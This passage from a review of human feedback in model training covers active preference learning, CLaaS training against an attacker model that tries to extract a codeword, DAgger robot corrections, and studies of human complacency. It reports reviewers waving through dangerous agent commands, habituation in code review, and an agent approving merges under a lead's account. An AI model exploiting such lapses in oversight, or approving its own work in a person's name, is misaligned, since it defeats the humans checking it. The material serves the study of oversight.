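where Δ is the difference in quality. If p is this probability, one answer carries information about Δ in proportion to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.045 when Δ = 3, so a near-tie is over five times as informative for someone trying to measure quality. But if the answer goes straight into training as an example of a better and a worse reply, the pair with the large gap is more useful. The person picks the better reply 95% of the time, and the contrast shows the model what to change.

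The results are too mixed to give a general figure for how many human labels active selection saves. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* proves a bound on the labels needed, but the bound depends on how difficult the particular problem is and is not a measured saving. Given the April comparison, a developer would be wise to assume the saving is close to zero until a test against random pairs, on its own model, shows otherwise.

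### Online Experiential Learning

A language model can also learn from what happens when it acts, without anyone labelling its outputs. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) test this at Microsoft Research with two text-based games. In Frozen Lake, the model crosses a small grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target. The researchers removed the rules from the instructions, so the model has to work them out from feedback, such as a message that it hit a wall.

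The method has two stages. First, the developer collects records of complete games and has the model read them one at a time. After each game, the model writes down general lessons, such as a likely rule or a winning strategy, and adds them to a list. The experiments used 15 to 50 games per list and made ten lists with different random seeds.

In the second stage, the developer trains the lessons into the model's weights. The developer takes positions from a further set of games and uses two versions of the model: a frozen "teacher" with the lessons in its context and a "student" without them. The student writes a reply, and training adjusts its weights so that the probability it gives each next word or part of a word moves closer to the teacher's. A round takes 20 or 100 updates on 64 samples each. Afterwards the student plays without the list, and the developer can release the student,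 collect new games and start again.

On Sokoban, a model with about four billion weights solved 7.5% of puzzles at first, 18.2% with the lessons in its context and 21.4% after training on them. When it trained on lessons from raw game records instead of a written summary, it solved only 7.8%. On Frozen Lake, a smaller model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies were too difficult for the smaller one.

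To limit forgetting, the method trains the student on its own replies instead of using replay. This tends to change a model less than training on replies from another source. On an instruction-following test, the Frozen Lake model stayed close to its original score, while a version trained on the teacher's replies got steadily worse. This is only one test of retention, and the games are tiny (the frozen lake is a three-by-three grid with two holes). Nobody checks the lessons, so a false rule that the model inferred from a few unlucky games would go into the weights along with the true ones.

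### CLaaS

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system that trains a model while it is answering requests. In the test, the model must follow several rules from its operator, such as never revealing a codeword, while a second model tries to persuade it to break them. The attacker gets up to three attempts per scenario and learns from its failures. A program checks each reply and gives a reward of 1 if the model followed every rule and 0 if it broke any.

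CLaaS saves each exchange with its reward in a buffer that holds up to 512 examples. Once the buffer has at least 32, a separate process draws 32 at random and uses them to update a small set of added weights (LoRA). It then loads the new weights into the running model and repeats the cycle as new conversations arrive. CLaaS reuses old examples, so unlike Cursor's method, it doesn't need fresh data after every update. It adjusts each old example's influence according to how much more or less likely the current model is to give the same reply than the model that originally gave it.

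Keeping each example for more updates helps only up to a point. With one of the training algorithms, the final success rate rose from 31.2% when the system discarded each example after one update to 43.9% when it kept examples for 25, but training collapsed at 50. The best algorithm, self-distillation, also learned from written feedback on each reply, and it reached 75.2% with examples kept for 50 updates. An untrained model succeeded 27.2% of the time, and a model that kept the feedback in its context instead of its weights succeeded 24.1% of the time. Written lessons had helped considerably in the Microsoft games, but Fallah and colleagues think old attacks are less useful here because each scenario brings a new combination of rules.

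The 75.2% covers all 100 scenarios, including those used for training. On scenarios the model had not yet seen, it averaged 61.2%, against 28.3% for the version that learned in context. Self-distillation also led to less forgetting, with performance on earlier scenarios falling 4.2 points from its peak, compared with 8.9. But all the scenarios belong to the same task, so the experiment didn't test whether the model became worse at other tasks, such as programming, or started refusing harmless requests. The buffer would not protect against such changes, because it holds only recent conversations.

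### What a recorded answer leaves out

When an experiment uses the true label in place of a supervisor's answer, every case has an answer available, and the quality of the answers doesn't decline over thousands of cases. Experiments with label budgets limit the number of answers but usually count each one equally, even though a query rule that looks for difficult cases probably sends people the ones that take longest. Csaba and colleagues also ignore difficulty when they delay all labels equally, while real reviewers may answer easy questions days before hard ones.

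Recorded labels can be wrong, and researchers can add more errors, delays or missing answers to a simulation. Which cases they choose for the errors matters, because random mistakes do much less damage than a reviewer consistently getting the same kind of case wrong. Abbas and colleagues expect wrong answers to do most harm when the detector has been trained on few examples, which is also when it most needs help. They leave trials with real inspectors to future work.

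A recorded stream, such as a file of photographs, also stays the same whatever the model predicts, but users may change their behavior in response to its output. A programmer who gets a bad suggestion from a coding assistant may rewrite the function, switch the assistant off or start accepting suggestions without reading them.

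## Robot trials: learning from human corrections

A robot's actions change what its cameras show next, so its mistakes affect the data it receives. In behavioural cloning, the simplest way to train a robot, a person demonstrates the task and the developer trains a policy (here, the network that turns observations into movements) to predict what the person did. For example, a good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving rarely show a car near the edge of the road. If the trained policy steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position the recordings hardly cover, where the policy is more likely to make another error that takes the car further out.

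More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve this. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The program often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert had never been there and so had never shown how to get out.

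### How errors compound

Suppose a policy makes the wrong choice on 1% of steps when tested on the expert's recordings, and a run lasts 100 steps. If each error affects only the step where it happens, the expected loss is one step. If the first error takes the car off the road for good, every later step is lost too, and the expected loss is about 37 steps.

Ross and Bagnell had earlier proved a general bound on the loss added by copying an expert. If the learner has an error rate of ε on the expert's states, and a run has T steps with a loss of at most 1 each, the added loss is at most T²ε. Here that is 100² × 0.01, or 100, which is the maximum loss for a run of this length. In some problems, the loss does grow with the square of T.

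The bound is much lower if the policy has an error rate of ε on the states it reaches itself and the expert could recover from its errors. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the added cost is at most uTε. With u = 1, the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the expert needs five steps to get the car back on course, u is 5 and so is the bound. If nobody can repair the damage, u can be as large as 100 and the advantage disappears, so systems that can make irreversible errors still need the guarantees about consulting a mentor before acting.

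### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to keep the error rate low in the states that the policy itself reaches. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recording. That policy then performs the task while the expert labels each moment with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the process. If a driving policy tends to drift towards the edge of the road, the next round of data includes the expert's instructions for steering back.

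The DAgger paper tested its method on one track of a racing game. A human expert supplied the correct joystick position for each image, and a simple linear controller steered five times a second. Each training round consisted of one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. A policy trained only on the expert's own laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15. An earlier method, which mixed policies from different rounds, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

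The paper's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. With limited data per round, it requires on the order of T² rounds for a lap of T steps, which is a million rounds for 1,000 steps if constants are ignored. The authors expect that a finer analysis would reduce this to roughly the order of T.

### Who decides when the human steps in

Drivers find it awkward to label a car's steering when they aren't controlling the car. They turn the wheel, but the car follows the policy, so they can't feel the effect of the correction. DAgger can also switch control between the driver and the policy at random, which may feel like a delay in the steering and make the driver overcorrect.

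In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy drives the car until the human supervisor sees it heading into danger and takes full control by turning the wheel. Once the car is safe, the supervisor presses a button to hand control back. The system records training labels only while the human is driving.

"HG-DAgger: Interactive Imitation Learning with Human Experts" compared behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars about 30 metres apart. All three started from a policy trained on 10,000 labels and then received up to 10,000 more over five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily in simulation, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds as the policy took over more of the driving.

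Kelly and colleagues also tested a real car with five layouts of simulated obstacles. The behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times in about a kilometre. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's had no collisions and stayed on the road. A difference of one collision over such a short distance is very weak evidence, and the researchers present the road test only as a reason for further trials.

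HG-DAgger is human-gated, meaning that a person, who must watch constantly and react quickly, decides when to intervene. In a robot-gated method, the system decides when to call for help. As Kelly and colleagues describe it, EnsembleDAgger applies query by committee to movements, so the robot acts only when several networks propose similar ones. The method does not specify how similar they must be.

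Kelly and colleagues used human interventions to set that threshold. They recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over, then averaged the last quarter of these readings, which came from the best-trained policies. In simulation, the finished policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations below the threshold and 7.5 in those above it. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning sign in this task, although the researchers didn't use it to switch control automatically.

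*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) adds a limit on the supervisor's workload and calls for help based on how novel or risky a situation is. The limit can be used to set the threshold for calling. If a supervisor can attend to 5% of steps, for instance, the system can call for help whenever its risk score is among the highest 5% of recent scores. This makes the workload predictable, but if more than 5% of steps are dangerous, the system won't call for help on some of them.

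### Act, ask or request a takeover

Disagreement between networks can also be harmless. If a cup can be grasped from either side, two networks may propose opposite movements that would both work. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) therefore have the robot compare the likely results of its actions with what the user asked for. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, treats an unclear instruction differently from a task the robot can't do.

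Suppose a user tells a robot arm to "move the cup to a bin" and there are two bins, one for clean cups and one for dirty ones. The policy generates ten possible sequences of movements. A second network, called a world model, predicts what the cameras would show after each one. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, describes each predicted result. The system merges matching descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". A language model then estimates how likely each option is to be what the user wants.

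These estimates are often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues correct them with conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a threshold from examples. For each of 80 scenarios with known correct answers, they recorded the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option. To cover 85% of new cases, the method sets the threshold so that this lowest probability reaches it in 69 of the 80 scenarios. The robot then keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.

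If the threshold were 0.35 and the model gave one bin a probability of 0.9, the robot would act. If the model gave the two bins 0.48 and 0.46, both would exceed the threshold and the robot would ask the user which one they meant. If only "none of the above" exceeded it, the robot would request a takeover, and a person would guide the arm with a hand-held controller.

The model also has to list what the user might have meant before it rates the options. One instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole, a model that evaluates only the options tends to choose that hole. A model that first lists possible intentions allows for a left-handed user and gives "none of the above" a reasonable probability.

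Yuan and colleagues ran 40 trials of each task, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones. These are the results for the cup:

| Method | Successes, clear instructions | Successes, ambiguous instructions | Share of steps with human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | – |
| EnsembleDAgger, after retraining | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16% |
| HG-DAgger, after retraining | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 10% |
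| Steering without calibration or questions | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | – |
| Uncertainty-aware steering, before retraining | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 | – |
| Uncertainty-aware steering, after retraining | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6% |

Most of the improvement came before the robot learned anything from corrections. Choosing among possible movements and asking questions raised the total from 14 successes in 40 attempts to 30, and retraining added four more. The pattern was similar in a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, where the total rose from 14 to 23 and then to 27. The two DAgger methods didn't choose among predicted results, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the new method's corrections were as training data.

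The retraining leaves the original policy's weights unchanged. A small additional network learns the difference between the human's movement and the one the policy would have made, and another network determines when to apply that correction. When the retrained robot generates ten options, it applies the correction to only five, which preserves its earlier ways of doing the task. The researchers then recalibrate the threshold because the robot now generates different movements.

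The saving in human effort depended on the task. When inserting a table leg into a hole, the robot needed intervention on 5% of steps with the new method, against 6% with HG-DAgger and 26% with EnsembleDAgger. In the simulated nut task, the figures were 5.8%, 20% and 27%. Each question counts as one step of intervention, even though a person may take several seconds to read and answer it, but the figures also leave out the time an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching without intervening.

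The 85% guarantee applies to the system keeping all the correct options, not to the arm completing the movement. It assumes that new situations resemble the 80 examples and that the predictions and descriptions are accurate. In the cup task, the test and calibration instructions came from the same list, so the trials didn't test how well the threshold works for unfamiliar phrasing.

### One supervisor, several robots

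These intervention rates matter most when one person supervises several robots. If ten robots each need help 6% of the time, independently of one another, at least two will need it at once about 12% of the time. If each needs help 16% of the time, the rate for EnsembleDAgger in the cup task, that overlap rises to about 49%. Human gating is even harder to extend to a fleet, because someone has to watch every robot to notice when it needs help.

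When requests for help overlap, the system has to rank them. Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods from 2022, gives each robot a priority score and assigns the available supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. What the score measures can change which robot gets help first. Suppose one robot is holding an unfamiliar cup safely above a table, while another is pressing a familiar part into the wrong hole. The supervisor would go to the first robot if the score measured novelty, but to the second if it measured the risk of damage. The robot left waiting also needs a safe way to pause.

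### Recovery data for large models

Collecting the wrong data is more expensive with larger robot models. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually adapt one to new work by collecting additional demonstrations of the whole task. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) instead collects demonstrations from the point where the model starts to need help.

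The researchers tested a model called π₀-FAST on ten simulated household tasks, with 50 attempts at each, and it succeeded in 299 of the 500 attempts (59.8%). As the model worked, a separate predictor used the probabilities of the model's chosen movements to estimate when it needed help. For five tasks on which the model performed poorly, the researchers restored the simulator to the first moment the predictor flagged, and an expert demonstrated how to finish the task from there. They then retrained the model on these demonstrations together with all its earlier data.

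The success rate rose to 72.4% with recovery demonstrations, compared with 60.2% with the same number of ordinary demonstrations from the start of each task. On the five tasks chosen for new data, the rates were 49.2% with recovery demonstrations and 33.2% with ordinary ones. Collecting a demonstration from every uncertain moment, instead of only the first in each attempt, took more work and gave an overall success rate of 68.4%, not significantly different from 72.4%.

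The 12-point advantage is probably an overestimate. Karli and Fitzgerald report the best checkpoint for each method, but they tested 20 checkpoints for recovery data and only seven for ordinary demonstrations, which gave the recovery method more chances to get a lucky result. At the seven stages of training where they tested both, the average success rate was 64.8% with recovery data and 57.1% with ordinary demonstrations, a gap of about eight points.

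The advantage also depended on how software used statistics from the data to rescale the robot's positions and movements before training. The main experiment recalculated those statistics with the new demonstrations included. When the researchers kept the original statistics, the best success rates were 61.6% with recovery data and 60.6% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for replay is clearer. When the model trained only on recovery demonstrations, its overall success rate fell to 28.4%. It succeeded in one of 250 attempts at the five tasks with new data, perhaps because demonstrations that begin halfway through a task don't show how to start it. DAgger avoids this by retraining on all its past data. Two alternatives to replay, a much lower learning rate and elastic weight consolidation, prevented most of the forgetting but left overall success at 62.8%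 and 61.4%, barely above the original model's.

Replaying only earlier data from the same ten tasks worked nearly as well as replaying everything, with 68.6% success overall. But when Karli and Fitzgerald replayed only data from the five tasks they were trying to improve, success on the other five fell to 83.6%, compared with 95.6% under full replay. To preserve an old skill, a developer apparently has to keep replaying examples of it, even when the new corrections are for other skills.

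All of these results come from a simulator that can return to any earlier state. A real robot can't undo a spilled drink for a second demonstration, so a person would have to take over as soon as the model signals for help, or set up a similar situation by hand.

### Asking when progress stalls

A robot learning by trial and error can also ask for help when its learning stops, whatever situation it is in. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) call this method SPARQ in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The robot requests a correction when its performance falls by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It then has to wait before asking again, and it stops asking once it has used up its query budget.

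Over 50,000 training steps, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube. Without help, it succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ, it succeeded 100% of the time and made 0.66 requests for help per successful grasp, about half as many as a robot that asked whenever it could. But a robot that asked at random also succeeded 100% of the time, with 0.63 requests per successful grasp.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task is so simple that help is useful at almost any time. They still see SPARQ's steadier rate of requests as an advantage because it might tire a supervisor less. That is plausible, but they report no human participants.

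### Who gave the corrections

These experiments provide little evidence about ordinary users. DAgger's labels came from one human expert for the racing game and from a planning program with full access to the game's internal state for Super Mario Bros. In the HG-DAgger road test, one person gave the steering commands while a separate safety driver watched the car. Kelly and colleagues call the person steering an expert but don't say whether that person was an author or a trained test driver. The recovery demonstrations in RECALL also came from an expert. In the policy-steering trials, a person corrected the arm by hand, but the requests came from a prepared list rather than from people who wanted something done.

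None of the main results compares supervisors, so they don't show how much the methods depend on a supervisor's skill. The methods all treat a correction as the right answer. A household user who guides an arm clumsily would add clumsy movements to its training data, and replay would keep reusing them.

The timing of a correction also matters in HG-DAgger, because the system sets its threshold from the level of disagreement at the moment the driver takes over. If disagreement grows as the car approaches danger, a driver who reacts late will produce a higher threshold, and a robot that used that threshold to decide when to call for help would call too late.

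## Studies of human attention: how well people watch and answer

When a robot's supervisor doesn't intervene, the robot may have acted correctly, or the supervisor may have missed a mistake. Psychologists have studied how well people notice rare events since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within the first half-hour, the volunteers began missing more of the jumps. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, later research confirmed this decline in vigilance, and several studies suggest that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours.

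### Software that usually works

People also stop checking software when it is reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this with 40 people in a flight simulation (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). In four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures.

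*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a 24-person experiment with the same design. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In the constant group, the software caught 14 of them in every block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between 14 and 9, so both groups had the same number left to catch on average. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

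The researchers had warned everyone that the software would miss some malfunctions, but also told them to concentrate on the other two tasks. The researchers suggest that people who see steady performance decide early how good the software is and stop questioning that judgment.

The effect seems to depend on people having other work to do. When participants in the 1993 study had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. A programmer reviewing an assistant's suggestions is also trying to finish a program, so the version with several tasks is the closer comparison. A paid reviewer with nothing else to do might do better, at least until their vigilance declines.

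The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The cause is less certain. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA expected 16 volunteers to daydream more when the automation was more reliable, but found no such link. With so few people, they could have missed a modest effect. It's also possible that complacent supervisors think about their other tasks instead of daydreaming.

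### When faults become rare

Evidence is mixed on whether supervisors miss more faults when faults are rarer. In the 24-person experiment, participants who had two malfunctions to catch in each block did no worse than those who had seven. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still caught fewer than people working without automation. The 2017 review adds that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. Faults in a released model are probably much rarer than one in eight but far more common than one in 10 million hours.

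If the rarity effect holds, a supervisor will catch a smaller share of a model's faults as the model improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 60 of them, so 40 get through. The developer then improves the model until only 10 in 1,000 changes are faulty, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a fault, catches two. The product is better because only eight faulty changes get through, even though the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%.

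If the reviewer was very careful, users can end up worse off even though the model makes a tenth as many faults. A reviewer who originally caught 95 of the 100 faults let five through. If her catch rate also falls to 20%, she lets through eight of the 10 that remain. A tenfold cut in faults can leave users worse off only if the reviewer was originally catching more than 90% of them.

The effect on training data is worse, because the log records a missed fault as an approval. Under Cursor's simplified reward rule (0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection), a faulty suggestion that people catch with probability c earns 0.75 − c on average. Training therefore discourages the fault only if people catch it more than 75% of the time. The average reward is −0.20 at a catch rate of 95%, but +0.55 at 20%, and even a reviewer who catches two faults in three trains the model to repeat them. As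 with approval by default, more of the same data doesn't correct the error, so the developer needs later evidence, such as a bug report traceable to the suggestion.

### People who answer a learner's questions

A system that asks for a label at least directs the person's attention to a particular case. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a robot called Simon to recognise simple pictures made from two paper shapes, such as a house (a pink triangle on top of a square). Each person taught one concept in each of four modes. Simon asked no questions in the first mode. In the other three, it asked after every example, only under certain conditions (such as when the last example had taught it nothing), or only when the teacher invited questions.

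When Simon was silent, only six of the 24 teachers conveyed the concept exactly. All three questioning modes produced significantly better results, with no significant difference among them, and teachers preferred them to silence. Without questions, people overestimated how much Simon had learned, which could lead them to stop too early. When Simon asked questions, they underestimated how much it had learned and often kept teaching after it had nothing left to learn, so the questions didn't make them give up but didn't save time either.

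Timing affected how people felt about the questions. Some teachers felt bombarded when Simon asked after every example, while others found that mode easy because they didn't have to think. Of the two less talkative modes, two thirds of teachers preferred the one in which they invited the questions themselves. Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to answer a larger share of questions when there were fewer of them, but people answered a smaller share. One possible reason they give is that more of Simon's questions were uninformative in the quieter modes, and teachers tended to notice and ignore these. Another is that teachers who had been in charge from the start were less willing to let Simon interrupt.

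These preferences are only rough evidence. Each questioning mode always came with the same concept, and teachers said that some concepts were more intuitive than others. Everyone also started with the silent mode. The sessions were short, so they provide little evidence about how labellers respond after many questions.

In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) use this study to argue that learners shouldn't treat people as oracles that answer every question. They stress that the constant questions annoyed people and that some teachers lost track of what they were teaching. They also cite similar findings by Guillory and Bilmes from a film recommendation system. Their summary is more negative than the original results, in which people preferred even the robot that asked the most questions to one that asked none.

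In Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, people found it easiest to say whether the robot had performed a skill correctly, but thought the robot smartest when it asked about a feature, such as whether the colour mattered. When 12 people learned tasks themselves, 82% of their questions were about features, and 81% were yes-or-no questions. Some ended in "right?", which usually meant that the person expected a yes. A coding assistant that asks "This is safe, right?" might get more agreement because the wording suggests that yes is the expected answer, although the study didn't test how wording changed people's answers.

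People also tend to give a learner more positive rewards than negative ones. Amershi and colleagues describe experiments by Knox and Stone in which this made many agents avoid the goal they were meant to reach. Suppose users give an average reward of 0.2 per step, plus 5 for reaching the goal, which ends the task. An agent that maximises its total reward then gains more by wandering for over 25 extra steps than by finishing. Knox and Stone later designed an algorithm that could learn from long-term human reward without this problem.

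### How users review and rate AI assistants

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look harder at a few substantial decisions than at many small ones.

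An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, though some of that decline may be because the people who reached 50 requests were faster clickers all along. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

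*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone is unlikely to prevent it. Many developers also found supervision mentally demanding, even though the agents reduced their workload.

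People who give an agent more autonomy do not always watch it less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users let the agent approve its own steps more often but also interrupted it more often. Those interruptions are probably more informative for training than the approvals.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

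Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the developers of all four main agents updated them during the study. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, which favours habituation, although that number also rises over time. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't show which explanation is right.

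Practice can also help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines 71 cases in which a coding agent's work contained a silent defect. To succeed, participants had to notice that the work didn't match the brief, fix it and check the fix. They sometimes failed even after seeing evidence of the defect, but they did better in the second round.

An approval may not come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a fintech startup in which an agent, using the technical lead's account, submitted the only approvals for 71 of 263 merges. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), an engineer describes having agents read the code and run the tests, then checking their findings before deciding whether to approve. The platform records this as one approval, as it would if the reviewer had read every line or none.

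Few users rate their exchanges with AI systems. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a programming assistant called Cider Chat had about 36,000 exchanges with it and rated about 200, or 0.6%. Those who do rate may be unusual, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate conversations that went very well or very badly. Explicit ratings can also be too generous. The user study in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found them more lenient than the same people's interview answers and only weakly correlated with them.

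### Remedies

Planted cases with known answers can be used to measure both how much reviewers miss and how far to trust their approvals. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous and reviewers approve all the safe ones. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, a command they approve still has about a 0.87% chance of being dangerous. If they catch 90%, the chance falls to about 0.10%. A developer could use these catch rates to decide how much weight to give each reviewer's approvals in training.

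It is less clear whether planted cases make people more attentive. They make faults more common, which should help if people miss faults because they are rare. But in the 24-person flight experiment, more frequent failures didn't help when their number stayed constant, whereas varying the number did. Developers might therefore do better to vary how many cases they plant, but this still needs to be tested with people who review AI output.

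Some evidence supports limiting how many questions a system asks. Simon learned about as well when it asked less often, though a study of 24 people could miss a modest difference. Anthropic's results suggest that a limit would help only a little with permission requests, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. However, a model trained on the check's verdicts would pick up another model's mistakes instead of learning from human judgment.

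Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but they tested neither. Moving reviewers from one agent's code to another's might not be enough, since those who worked with several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts. That comparison is small, but it suggests giving reviewers a break from all agents' code. Rotation also has a drawback if it takes reviewers away from code they know well.

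Adding a second reviewer would still leave most dangerous commands uncaught. If two people each independently catch 13.6% of them, together they catch about 25%, and matching the automated check would take about 15 people. Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent. Two engineers who read the same agent's summary of a change could easily miss the same fault. The 2010 review finds that automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid even when it is wrong, affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

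A developer who treats silence as missing data won't count it as approval. Suppose half of the 200 Cider Chat ratings had been negative. Counting every unrated exchange as satisfactory would put dissatisfaction at about 0.3%, while ignoring them would put it at 50%. Neither figure is reliable, because the people who chose to rate may differ from the rest. A better estimate requires asking a random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply.

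Developers should apply the same rule to actions that nobody reviewed. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. When a command runs under such a setting, developers should log that no person judged it.

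## Experiments with careless, persuadable and malicious users

Careful, careless and malicious answers can look the same in a log, so researchers measure the damage from bad feedback by planting bad users in experiments where the right answers are already known. The clearest such test is SafetyMix, from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). A classifier learns to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones, such as insults, by training on messages that users have labelled. Half of the users are "helpers", who label correctly, and the other half are "trolls".

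The messages come from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers, a tenth of them unsafe. For half of the pool, the writers tried to make the messages hard to classify, for instance by being offensive without swearing. Each experiment uses only 200 messages for training, about ten per user, and another 24 for validation. The researchers test the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages and give the safe and unsafe groups equal weight, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have an error rate of 50%.

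The error rate was 4% when all users were helpers. It rose to 31% when half of the users were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, which made about 40% of all training labels false.

### Judging users as well as examples

The most successful filter looks for suspicious users first and suspicious labels second:

1. The developer splits the training data into parts. For each part, a classifier trained on the other parts predicts the labels.
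2. For each user, the developer counts how often the labels disagree with these predictions, and discards everything from users above a set threshold.
3. For the remaining users, the developer discards only the labels that disagree.
4. A new classifier, trained on what is left, cleans the validation messages in the same way. The final classifier then trains on the cleaned data.

The second step works because trolls mislabel repeatedly. Suppose the checking classifier is wrong about 25% of messages, and its errors are independent. It then disagrees with 25% of a helper's labels and with 65% of the labels from a troll who flips 80% of them. One disagreement is therefore weak evidence of trolling, but over ten messages, rejecting users with at least five disagreements catches about 91% of these trolls and wrongly rejects about 8% of helpers.

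SafetyMix includes six kinds of troll. The last column gives the error rate when the researchers used the true labels to remove every troll example.

| Troll | Behaviour | No filter | Suspect examples removed | Suspect users and examples removed | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips 80% of labels on ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Flips 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
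| Lazy | Labels mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Submits only disguised unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Checking users helped most against trolls who always give the same label, and made no difference with lazy trolls. Discarding whole users without checking the remaining labels was less effective, with an error rate of 23% for standard trolls. Even trolls supply some correct labels, and losing many of these harms a classifier that has only 200 examples. With standard trolls, the combined filter found 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of what it removed was good data. When all the users were helpers, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

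A gentler method scores each label by combining the probability the checking classifier assigns to it with the average probability for the same user's other labels. With equal weights, a label rated 0.6 scores 0.7 if the user's other labels average 0.8, but 0.45 if they average 0.3. This method did no harm when all users were helpers and reduced the error rate with standard trolls to 15%.

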